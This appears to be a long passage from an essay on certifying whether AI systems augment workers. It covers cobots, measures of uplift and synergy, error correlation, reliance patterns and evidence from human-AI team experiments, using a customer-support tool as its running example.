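Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, expresses the dependence on the workplace in an equation that can be written as φ = φ₀(D) × g(W, H). φ is the factor by which AI multiplies workers' productivity, D is the amount of AI the firm has installed, W is the design of the workplace, including who has authority to decide, and H is the part of the workforce's ability that AI can augment. If φ₀ is 1.3, a workplace with g at 1.2 gets a multiplier of 1.56, and one with g at 0.8 gets only 1.04.

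Espinal Maya uses the equation to argue that firms with identical technology can get very different results. But if the equation also held when a firm replaced one system with another, it would help a certifier. A system with a φ₀ of 1.5 would give multipliers of 1.8 and 1.2. It would beat the first system in both workplaces, so a tester could rank the two in a single laboratory office.

The real ranking could easily reverse depending on whether anyone checks the drafts. A tool that writes persuasive drafts but occasionally gets a refund wrong might be the better choice where agents edit them and the worse one where nobody reads them. A single number for the system could not represent both results of a study Espinal Maya also cites, in which consultants using GPT-4 improved their performance by 40% on some tasks and did 19 percentage points worse on others.

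The comparison with drugs has practical limits too. A doctor normally checks whether the patient fits the approval and doesn't save money by getting it wrong, but the broadband company can save money by giving its agents less time for each draft, and nobody outside would notice. General-purpose models also have far more uses than most drugs. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai in its January 2026 edition, so certifying the model task by task would take thousands of trials, each with its own users and comparison. A provider could realistically do this for a billing tool, but not for everything its model can do.

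### Machines that cannot finish the job alone

A system might avoid these conditions altogether if it could not do the job without a person. The clearest example is the original cobot, short for collaborative robot, which Michael Peshkin and Edward Colgate developed at Northwestern University in the 1990s. Factories now use the word for powered robot arms, but the original could not move under its own power.

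*"Cobots" work with people* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1996) describes the simplest cobot, a single wheel on a flat surface with a handle above it. A person pushes the handle. A sensor measures the push, and a computer steers the wheel to point in a chosen direction, but no motor makes the wheel roll. If α is the steering angle, the sideways speed V_y and the forward speed V_x must satisfy V_y / V_x = tan α. The computer therefore controls the direction of travel, while the person supplies all the motion.

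The computer turns the wheel to follow the person's push, so the device moves as freely as furniture on castors until it reaches a boundary that someone has defined in software. The computer then points the wheel along the boundary. Pushing harder only moves the device along it, and the person feels what seems to be a hard, smooth wall. A conventional robot would need motors strong enough to push back. Peshkin and Colgate suggested using cobots for computer-assisted surgery and car assembly, where a powerful robot could be too dangerous to work in direct contact with people. They later described the cobot as a way for a worker and a machine to share a load, improving both ergonomics and productivity.

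An inspector could verify that the device cannot move by itself by sending it every possible steering command on a workbench, with no workers present, and confirming that it stays still. Peshkin and Colgate write that "no amount of malevolent steering" could make it do so. The sceptic's first premise is not a problem here, because the device depends on human effort whoever owns it.

The inspector would have verified human involvement. Suppose an experienced fitter used to guide a car door into its frame by eye. With a software wall that steers the door into place, a recruit might do it on the first morning, and the manufacturer could pay a recruit's wage. The cobot still can't move unless someone pushes it, but the fitter's skill may have lost value, as with the headset for aircraft mechanics, which needs a wearer but not a trained one. The cobot's inability to move by itself doesn't guarantee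 good work either, since someone could put the wall in the wrong place.

An electric drill divides the work the other way round, with the motor supplying the force and the person deciding where to make the hole. The drill can't choose the spot itself, but a factory can mount much the same motor and bit on a computer-controlled frame and drill holes without a person guiding it. Another machine could likewise push the cobot's handle. A certificate based on what a machine can't do alone would therefore have to prohibit such additions, even though it needs no conditions about the user's experience or pay.

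With a general-purpose language model, the addition is much easier to make, because the human's remaining part usually consists of reading, writing or clicking, and software can do all three. If the provider leaves out the function that sends replies, so that a human agent has to copy each draft into an email, a programmer at the broadband company could write a short script to do the copying. If the provider requires an agent to type an instruction first, another program can supply it. If someone has to check the draft, the company can ask the same model to check it.

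Providers also have little reason to make general-purpose models unable to finish a job, since they sell them largely on how many tasks they can complete. But a small model trained only to highlight the account entries relevant to a complaint could not write the reply, whatever its settings. The human agent would have to write every letter, so the company would give up much of the time that a drafting tool saves. The company could also connect a second model to do the writing. The highlighter would still be unable to finish the job, but the office would no longer need the agent.

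### Traits that can stay with the system

Some narrower traits, such as asking before acting, don't require the system to be incapable of anything. A tester could send the support tool 200 invented complaints, 50 of which call for a refund or the closure of an account, and count how often it acts without requesting confirmation. To pass, the tool might have to request confirmation in at least 49 of those 50 cases. The test needs no support agents, and another laboratory could repeat it with the same complaints.

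Another is signalling uncertainty. The tool could attach a level of confidence to each statement in a draft, such as 90% for "you were charged twice in March". The tester would compare the statements with the accounts and check whether about nine in ten of those marked 90% are correct. The test would show whether the confidence levels are accurate for complaints like those tested, and a bank with different complaints would need to test again.

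There is some evidence that such habits can come from the model. Handa and colleagues found that active listening was the second most common skill in Claude's responses, which they attributed mainly to default behaviours, such as rephrasing the user's words and asking clarifying questions, rather than to users looking for a listener. A deployer may be able to switch off a default with one line of instructions, so a certificate could cover only configurations that keep it, unless the provider locked the setting.

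These traits don't amount to augmentation, although they may make it easier. Wu and colleagues say people need competence, time, information and authority to oversee an AI system properly. A tool can supply information by marking a doubtful refund or showing the account entry behind it. It could also make mistakes easier to reverse, for instance by holding each reply for ten minutes before sending it. But the employer decides whether agents have the time to check a reply and the authority to change it.

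In the office where nobody reads the drafts, requests for confirmation would go unanswered until someone wrote a script to approve them all. The tool would still ask before issuing each refund, so a certificate to that effect would be accurate in both offices. Benchmarks for some helpful traits already exist, but experiments with users are needed to show whether systems that score well on them make people perform better.

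## How joint performance is measured

An experiment on whether a system helps its users needs scores on the same cases for people working alone, the system working alone, and people using the system. Published studies don't always include all three scores, and a missing one can make a system look more helpful than it is.

### Uplift, synergy and the two baselines

Accuracy is the share of cases someone gets right. Let a_H be the accuracy of people alone, a_S that of the system alone, and a_T that of the team, meaning people's final answers once they have used the system. Then:

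- uplift: a_T > a_H
- synergy: a_T > max(a_H, a_S)

Some answers can be wrong by different amounts. A support agent working out a refund can be off by £2 or £200, so a tester might use a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. Lower is better, so uplift becomes L_T < L_H and synergy becomes L_T < min(L_H, L_S). *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the usual measure of the size of the synergy as min(L_H, L_S) − L_T.

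The two scales can give different results. Suppose that over 100 complaints, agents alone get 30 refunds wrong, by £900 in total, and the tool alone gets 20 wrong, by £10 each. Agents with the tool get 15 wrong, one by £500 and the other 14 by £10 each. The team has synergy in accuracy because it makes fewer errors than either the agents or the tool alone. Its errors total £640, which is less than the agents' £900 but more than the tool's £200, so in pounds it has uplift but no synergy.

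Comparing the team's score with the person-alone score shows whether people gained anything from the system, and comparing it with the system-alone score shows whether they added anything to it. If agents get 70% of complaints right alone and 78% with a tool that would get 85% right by itself, the uplift is 8 points, but the company loses 7 points by letting agents decide. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues note in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (2025) that many studies show teams beating people who work alone without checking whether the teams also beat the AI. Where researchers do check, the team usually does worse than the AI alone. A hospital whose doctors must sign every report might reasonably care only about uplift, but it would still want to know if its doctors were making the system's reports worse.

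A system that can't finish the job alone has a system-alone score of zero, so any uplift it produces also counts as synergy. For example, a model that only highlights account entries resolves no complaints by itself.

The person-alone score is becoming harder to get. According to the forum post *Cyborg evals*, people have become so used to engineering with AI that their performance on software tasks in 2026 can't fairly be compared with their performance in 2024. The post proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next one. A buyer could use that comparison to decide whether to upgrade, but not to find out whether either model makes people perform better than they would without one.

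### How shared mistakes limit a team

How much a person and a system could gain from each other depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases, which their separate accuracy figures don't show. Error correlation measures this as the ordinary correlation between "the person is wrong" and "the system is wrong" across a set of cases. At 0, the system is just as likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong as on the others.

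Suppose an agent has to decide whether each customer is owed a refund. The agent is wrong on 30% of complaints, the tool on 20%, and the error correlation is 0.5. The chance that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.152

If the agent's final answer is always one of the two original answers, the team cannot get these 15.2% of complaints right, so its accuracy is at most 84.8%. The other figures follow by subtraction. For example, the agent is wrong and the tool right on 30 − 15.2 = 14.8% of complaints.

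| | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65.2% | 56% |
| Only the tool right | 14.8% | 24% |
| Only the agent right | 4.8% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 15.2% | 6% |
| The two disagree | 19.7% | 38% |
| Highest accuracy from picking an answer | 84.8% | 94% |
| Disagreements to settle correctly for uplift | over 25% | over 37% |
| Disagreements to settle correctly for synergy | over 75% | over 63% |

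The last two rows show how often the agent has to choose correctly when it and the tool disagree. With a correlation of 0.5, the team starts with the 65.2% that both get right, and the two disagree on 19.7%. From 65.2%, the team needs 4.8 points to match the agent's own 70%, or about a quarter of the disagreements. It needs 14.8 points to match the tool's 80%, or about three quarters of them.

So an agent could show uplift here without exercising any judgement. An agent who tossed a coin at every disagreement with the tool would be 75% accurate, five points better than working alone. Approving everything the tool suggests would give 80%, which is ten points of uplift but no synergy. A tool could therefore receive a certificate based on uplift even if its users had stopped thinking about the complaints.

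When the agent's and the tool's mistakes are less correlated, their maximum joint accuracy is higher and synergy is easier to reach. With these error rates, the correlation can't exceed about 0.76. At that correlation, the agent is never right when the tool is wrong, so no way of choosing between their answers can be more accurate than the tool alone.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, also argue that shared mistakes limit what a team can gain by combining answers and confidence levels. They exclude dialogue in which the person and the system arrive at an answer that neither had before. Hemmer and colleagues describe how such an answer could arise in radiology. A radiologist suspects a malignant tumour, while an AI finds no cancer. The radiologist then looks at the regions the AI relied on, remembers something in the patient's history, and correctly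 concludes that the tumour is benign.

Hemmer and colleagues use an example of 25 cases to separate two sources of gain: choosing the better of the person's and the AI's answers, and finding a correct answer that neither had. The AI gets 13 cases wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and both are wrong on 5. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would fix 8 of the AI's 13 errors, and the other 5 would need a new answer. The team makes 9 errors. It fixes 3 of the AI's errors by using the person's answers and 3 by finding new answers, but it gets 2 cases wrong that the AI had right. The net reduction of 4 errors is 31% of the AI's 13.

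Ferrario prefers a stricter benchmark, at least for high-stakes decisions. It compares the team with the better of the two answers in each case, rather than with the better performer overall. The team in the example fails because it made 9 errors, and always picking the better answer would have left only 5. A team that only picks between two answers can never beat this benchmark. If the answer is an amount of money, though, a team can beat it by combining the two answers. For example, if the agent estimates a refund of £40, the tool estimates £60 and the right amount is £50, the average is more accurate than either estimate.

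### Eight patterns of reliance

To see where a team gains and loses, a tester can record the person's first answer, the system's answer and the final answer for each case. Each answer can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call these reliance patterns in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* The last two columns below show what each pattern adds to the team's score compared with the person alone and the system alone.

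| Person at first | System | Final answer | Name | Against person | Against system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | +1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | −1 | 0 |
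| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | −1 | −1 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 0 | 0 |

Synergy means that both of the last two columns add up to more than zero. The condition is simpler if the final answer never departs from one on which the person and the system agree. Synergy then requires two things, and together they are enough:

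- Human correction: the person sticks to a right answer against a wrong system more often than to a wrong answer against a right system.
- Algorithmic correction: the person switches from a wrong answer to the system's right one more often than from a right answer to the system's wrong one.

If people sometimes abandon an answer that both they and the AI had given, the margin in each comparison must also exceed the net damage from doing so. A tester can use these conditions to identify which habit is preventing the team from achieving synergy, but not to predict whether a new team will have it, because checking them requires the team's final answers.

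Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of results from medical studies. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, then gave a final one. In the table, "human correction" shows how many right answers clinicians kept when the AI was wrong, then how many wrong answers they kept when the AI was right. "Algorithmic correction" shows how many times they switched to a right answer, then to a wrong one. The error correlations are calculated from the published counts.

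| Task | Clinicians | AI | Final | Human correction | Algorithmic correction | Error correlation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 to 238 | 46 to 21 | 0.04 | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 to 102 | 71 to 12 | 0.35 | No |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 to 649 | 376 to 75 | 0.16 | No |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 to 350 | 184 to 61 | 0.37 | No |
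| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 to 9 | 38 to 5 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 to 345 | 174 to 141 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 to 251 | 827 to 540 | 0.36 | Yes |

All seven studies show uplift, and three show synergy. Low error correlation did not guarantee synergy. In the knee-scan study, the correlation was only 0.04, and choosing the correct answer whenever either the clinician or the AI had it would have given about 95% accuracy, but the clinicians' final accuracy was 77%. The colorectal study showed synergy despite a higher correlation of 0.36.

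The gain was largest for the spinal X-rays, at about 9 points. Clinicians abandoned 16 answers that they and the AI had both got right and corrected only 10 that both had got wrong, but their other corrections more than made up for this net loss. The study used only 12 X-ray images, so a different 12 could have given a very different result.

In all four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who failed to correct its mistakes. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that users can come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop catching its mistakes.

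The counts suggest nearly the opposite problem, that clinicians changed their answers too rarely. In those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85% to 91% of the time, but those who were wrong when the AI was right switched only 16% to 41% of the time. Keeping wrong answers lowered their accuracy more where the AI was better. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have encouraged them to stick with their first answer. In the colorectal study, by contrast, clinicians gave up 36% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and still reached synergy because they also accepted 77% of the AI's right answers when they were wrong.

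Seven sets of results are not enough to establish why synergy seems so rare with strong systems. Five of them used a simulated AI, so the researchers decided which mistakes the clinicians had to catch. The other two used a real AI, and both found synergy.

### Why accurate confidence levels do not guarantee a gain

A simple way to settle disagreements between the tool and the agent is to follow whichever is more confident. This can be worse than relying on either one alone, even when both have accurate, or calibrated, confidence levels.

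Suppose the agent and the tool each estimate the chance that a customer is owed a refund, over 350 complaints:

| Agent's estimate | Tool's estimate | Complaints | Refund owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| 40% | 90% | 50 | 20 |

The agent and the tool are both calibrated. The agent gives a 90% estimate for 300 complaints, and 270 of those customers are owed a refund. The agent gives a 40% estimate for 50 complaints, and 20 of those customers are owed one. The same is true of the tool. Paying whenever the agent's estimate is above 50% gives the right decision on 300 complaints, and so does applying the same rule to the tool's estimate. When the two disagree, the 90% estimate is the more confident one, so following the more confident estimate means paying every customer, which is right for only 290 complaints. Averaging gives 65% for each disagreement,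 so it also means paying every customer and being right on 290.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that every fixed rule of this kind has a similar weakness. Their theorem assumes a yes-or-no question, two or more predictors with calibrated probabilities, and a rule that turns those probabilities into an answer without randomness. If the rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate predictor, however the predictors' estimates are related, it must essentially always follow the same predictor.

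Following a calibrated predictor is always safe only when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and even 95% isn't enough. This suggests a modest division of work in which one side makes the decisions and the other overrides only obvious errors.

Synergy is still possible under the theorem. Someone who had seen the table above would refuse the refund whenever the agent and the tool disagreed, and would be right on 310 complaints. Peng and colleagues explain that successful methods for combining predictions rely either on independent predictions or on learning how the predictors behave together. A real support agent can also read the complaint itself, which the theorem's rules don't take into account. But the result does rule out certifying a gain from two separate tests. Even if the tool and the staff are both well calibrated, the tester has to test them together or have data on how their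 answers are related.

### Adding human time and computing power

Accuracy on a fixed set of cases doesn't measure how long people spent on them. Brynjolfsson called for benchmarks beyond imitation in *The Turing Trap* and has since helped propose some that can measure the time people spend. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers should use centaur evaluations more, in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page on the project, *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists what such an evaluation has to specify: who the people are and what training they may have, what they and the model can see and do, and how the result is scored.

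The page summarises performance as a production function, the economist's formula for how inputs become output:

Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget (in tokens, for example), and L is human time in minutes. The three scores are f(0, L) for people alone, f(K, 0) for the system alone, and f(K, L) for the team. Researchers can also report how much performance changes with one more minute, ∂f/∂L, and with one more token, ∂f/∂K.

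Economists call K a complement to L if more K makes an extra minute of L more valuable (∂²f/∂K∂L > 0). Meeting this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for synergy. The invented figures below give the percentage of difficult complaints resolved correctly.

| Human time per complaint | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75 | 90 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 85 | 65 |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 88 | 85 |
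| Gain from the second 10 minutes | 10 | 3 | 20 |

With 20 minutes per complaint, both tools give uplift. Tool A also gives synergy, because the joint score of 88 is higher than the separate scores of 60 and 75. But it cuts the value of the second ten minutes from 10 points to 3, which gives the broadband company a reason to allow agents less time. Tool B doubles the value of those ten minutes, perhaps because agents overrule good drafts when hurried but learn not to when they have more time. It passes the economist's test at that point but fails on synergy. Because it scores 90 without an agent, more than it does with one, a company that cared only about accuracy would remove the agents.

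The figures measure performance, not pay. The result of the economist's test also depends on the scale used. When a score is capped at 100%, people can add less once a tool is good, so the same tool might fail the test on accuracy but pass it on the number of complaints resolved.

A model that is good at doing a job may be poor at helping someone else do it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities on seven work tasks. Each model either produced the work itself or wrote guidance for a weaker model, which then produced it. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the best model at doing the work was not the best helper on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models. Because the guidance went to a model rather than a person, the study can't show which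 system would help a person most, but its results make it risky to assume that the model best at doing the work will.

Centaur evaluations with people remain rare. The Stanford page mentions the cost and time of human studies, the difficulty of reproducing them, and the lack of trusted simulated users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab was still preparing its own centaur evaluations. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) also criticise the field's focus on superhuman autonomous performance. In the conclusion, they accept that the obstacles to changing this focus are real but call them "surmountable".

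### Sharing a case or dividing the cases

A company can gain from using people and AI together even if they never work on the same case. Suppose half of the broadband company's complaints are simple and half are disputes. The tool gets 95% of simple complaints and 50% of disputes right, and agents get 80% and 75%. Over all complaints, the tool alone would score 72.5% and the agents alone 77.5%. If the tool answers every simple complaint and the agents take every dispute, the company scores 85%. This result meets the formula for synergy, even though no agent used the tool to do better work.

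*Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* (Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity exists when people are better at some tasks and the AI at others. Within-task complementarity is what people gain from the AI's advice on a task they are doing themselves. In the paper's model, more between-task complementarity favours automation, and more within-task complementarity favours augmentation.

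Within a task, the gain depends on how well people tell good advice from bad. Let r be the share of the system's correct advice that a person accepts when they would otherwise have been wrong, and s the share of its incorrect advice that they accept when they would otherwise have been right. Let R be the system's odds of being right divided by the person's. Fügener and colleagues show that the person with advice beats both the person alone and the system alone when:

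s/r < R < (1 − s)/(1 − r)

Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and has r = 0.8 and s = 0.2, so synergy requires R to be between 0.25 and 4. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, R is about 1.7 and the agent reaches 86.4%, which is synergy. If the provider improves the tool to 95%, R rises to about 8 and the agent reaches 92.1%, which is less than the tool would achieve alone. The synergy disappears once the tool's accuracy passes roughly 90%. A certificate of synergy could therefore lapse because the tool improved, even though the agent is as discerning as before and customers are getting better answers.

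Fügener and colleagues tested their framework with data from a 2019 experiment in which people recruited online sorted 100 images into ten categories. The AI alone got 77 right. They used the results to simulate different ways of dividing the work, and compared each with having one person classify every image unaided. Accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points when the AI classified every image, by 11.7 when people received advice on every image, and by 19.5 with the framework's mixture of methods.

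With enough staff for one person per image, that mixture gave the 64 easiest images to the AI. One person with AI advice classified each of the next 16, and several people without AI classified each of the 20 hardest. Of the 19.5 points, the economists attributed 16.9 to substituting AI for people, 3.0 to moving people to other images, and −0.4 to augmentation. In a version with high within-task complementarity, augmentation contributed 6.1 points. An image classifier from that period is a poor guide to current systems, but an evaluator could use the same method to find out whether a company's gain came from helping people or from reassigning them.

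A tester who wants to know whether the tool augments agents should therefore score the cases where agents use it. A score for the whole support desk might be more useful to the company's customers, but it can't separate the two kinds of gain.

### One result on one set of cases

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to using synergy as the standard for judging human-AI teams. Researchers usually define synergy by whether the team's loss on one dataset was lower than both the human's and the AI's when each worked alone. This yes-or-no result doesn't reflect how large the gain was or how much extra time went into checking each case. A human and an AI that both perform poorly can pass by doing slightly better together. An average gain can also hide a loss for one group, such as patients with a rare condition.

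The result also comes too late to help with any particular decision. A tester needs the right answers to calculate it, but a doctor has to decide whether to trust the AI before anyone knows the patient's diagnosis. A single result doesn't show what will happen when the patients change, the doctors gain experience or the provider updates the model.

Ferrario and colleagues still treat synergy as evidence that a person and a system, working together in a set way on a set task, form a reliable process. The evidence is defeasible, meaning later findings can outweigh it. It is stronger if the gain is large enough to matter, lasts over time and through updates, and doesn't depend on exhausting the people involved. It also needs support from other evidence, such as training, monitoring after deployment and separate results for relevant groups.

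This answers much of the objection, because nobody expects a single blood test to settle a diagnosis either. But the philosophers want the evidence for a different purpose, which is to decide when a patient or regulator can reasonably accept the team's answer. They acknowledge that a perfect AI with a doctor who always defers to it could be reliable, even though synergy would be impossible. A patient might be happy with that arrangement, but it would be odd to say it augments the doctor.

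The record also applies only to a particular process. Different qualified people can take part, but the task, the way of working and the AI have to stay the same. If the provider of a support tool replaces its model every month, a tester would have to start a new record each time or justify carrying over the old results.

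## What human-AI team experiments show about the system's contribution

On average, people perform better with an AI system than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, found this pattern, the first mostly for older kinds of AI and the second for generative AI.

### The average result

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Its AI agents search for new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, so the analysis updates automatically. The figures below date from 26 October 2026.

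To compare results measured in different units, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary). If support agents resolve seven complaints an hour on average, with a standard deviation of two, a g of 0.5 means one more complaint an hour.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
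| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Uplift (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The same three researchers did both analyses, using almost entirely different sets of studies. The synergy figure for 2026 is based on much less evidence than the uplift figure, because only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone.

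MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives two examples from the 2024 analysis, which covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and July 2023. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI improved people's accuracy on the reviews by 14 points, but a hotel website would still have got results 4 points more accurate by using the AI alone. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, thinks that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

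In 2026, average synergy is still negative in a pool of studies that all used generative AI. The 2024 results had given some reason to hope that generative AI would do better, because synergy was positive on average in content-creation tasks. However, only about 10% of the papers included such tasks.

In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also compared experiments with different features. Uplift was larger where the AI alone beat the person alone, which happened mostly in decision tasks. It was also larger where the AI explained its answers, and smaller for crowdworkers than for other participants. Both uplift and synergy were greater where the person and the AI divided the work between them, though some of that gain may come from reassigning work rather than helping people do it. The researchers treat all these comparisons as exploratory. They tested one feature at a time, so the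 larger uplift with explanations, for example, may be due to other differences between the experiments.

The averages have weaknesses too. Smaller experiments reported larger uplift, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a second check found no sign of missing studies. The averages also combine measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work. A second AI agent, from a different model family, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The sign of the synergy result looks fairly secure, since it stayed negative, at −0.20, without eight outlying experiments.

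### What one trial can predict

The results behind these averages differed widely between experiments. I², the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences and not chance, was 92.9% for uplift and 93.8% for synergy.

I² is a proportion, so it doesn't directly show how far apart the true effects are, but a rough calculation is possible. Let s be the sampling error of a typical result, and τ the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. Then:

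I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

If each experiment had two groups of 50 people, s would be about 0.2 and τ for uplift about 0.72. If the true effects also follow a bell curve around 0.53, about 23% of them would be below zero, meaning people did worse with the AI. With 100 people in each group, that share would be about 15%. These percentages are only rough, because the real experiments varied in size and design.

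Suppose the broadband company runs a trial of its support tool and finds a g of 0.5, with a margin of error of 0.1. Adding more agents would shrink the margin by reducing s but would not change τ. The margin describes how accurately the company has measured its own support desk. A bank reading the certificate needs to know how much results vary between support desks, and a trial at one company cannot measure that.

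Support desks that use the same tool probably differ less from one another than the experiments in the meta-analysis, which covered very different tasks, people and systems. A certifier could check this by repeating the trial at ten companies and publishing the range of results. Limiting the certificate to similar workplaces would be cheaper, but the exploratory comparisons don't yet reliably show which workplaces are similar enough.

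### A classroom experiment that found synergy

Some human-AI teams outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a classroom game in which they decided each period how many units of a product to order. Each sale earned a profit, each leftover unit cost money to store, and orders could arrive late or never.

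Every participant played three games that used real sales data, working in a different way in each. The researchers randomised which way of working went with which game, and also ran the games with no person involved. The scores below are profits on a common scale.

| Who places the orders | What help they get | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula | None | 0.376 |
| Language model | The formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
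| Person | The formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person | The language model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model | The formula's recommendation, and a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues' baseline for each game was the better of two averages, the language model's and that of the "human alone" group, who had only the formula. This baseline averaged 0.484 across the three games, and people who saw the language model's recommendation beat it by 0.05, or about 10%. The researchers chose it because it reflects how many firms already work, and it suits a firm that wants to know what a language model would add to its existing software.

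The players gained by noticing things that the model failed to account for. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock in transit. The language model didn't always correct this error, and players ordered more than it recommended. In another game, where the product was a blazer, players ordered less than the model recommended during summer and more as autumn approached.

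The last row of the table may matter most for certification. When the model placed the orders and people could only guide it, the score was 0.464, slightly below what the model scored alone. The people and the model were the same as in the successful arrangement, so the synergy depended on who made the final decision, which a deployer can change with a setting.

The average can also mislead about individuals. For example, two players might score 0.4 and 0.6 alone, while a model scores 0.5. If the weaker player copies the model and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.5 and 0.6. Their average of 0.55 is higher than both the model's score and the players' average alone, which are each 0.5, even though neither player did better than they could have by working alone or copying the model.

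Checking for this directly would require each person's score with and without the model in the same game, but each person played each game only once. Baek and colleagues proved that comparing two separate groups still gives a minimum for the share of people who benefit:

share who benefit ≥ F_a(t) − F_b(t), for any score t

Here F_a(t) is the share of people whose better score without collaboration, either their own or the model's, is at most t. F_b(t) is the share who score at most t when they collaborate. If 90% of people would score at most 0.5 without collaborating, and only 40% score that low when they collaborate, at least 50% must have gained from collaborating.

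Based on the largest gap in each of the three games, the minimums are 60%, 30% and 36%. With only about 23 people per group, some gap would appear by chance even if the groups did not really differ, so these minimums are probably somewhat too high. The average individual gain was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

### How much of a gain belongs to the system

When someone gets better results with a tool, part of the gain may come from that person's skill in using it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to separate this skill from the AI's contribution. They reanalysed data from *ChatBench*, by Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions from a set of 396 in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person typically answered three questions without AI and then nine with a chatbot, which was randomly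 assigned to be either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current systems.

The analysis starts from a standard formula in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Each person has one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ. Each question has one difficulty for people alone and another for people with AI. If both difficulties are 0, someone with a θ of 0.2 and a κ of 1.2 has a 55% chance of answering correctly alone and a 77% chance with AI, a gain of 22 percentage points. Estimating ability and difficulty together prevents people who happened to get easy questions from looking more able than they are. Three answers reveal little about any one person, so the researchers draw conclusions only about the whole group.

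This model, which gives each person two abilities, predicted the answers better than a simpler one that gives each person a single ability. The correlation between working well alone and working well with AI was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to estimate. So the best solo performers were likely, but not certain, to be among the best with AI.

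The average gain was 16 percentage points with Llama-3.1-8B and 24 with GPT-4o. Riedl and Weidmann call this gain synergy, but it is uplift because they measure it against people working alone. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, and the researchers see no clear advantage for either model.

Because users were randomly assigned to models, the 8-point difference is a fair estimate of what replacing one system with the other would do for these users. But the ranges overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller, even though 8 points would look decisive to someone comparing product labels. Overlapping ranges don't rule out a real difference, so a tester should calculate the uncertainty of the difference itself. The models alone scored 71% and 39%, a 32-point gap, most of which disappeared once people were involved.

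Some of the gain must come from people copying right answers, but people also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Chang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They looked at conversations where someone reached the right answer to a question that the model, tested alone, got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of them, the model had given the person the right answer. The gain is hard to credit to the system alone, because the person's way of asking had produced an answer that the benchmark's wording had not.

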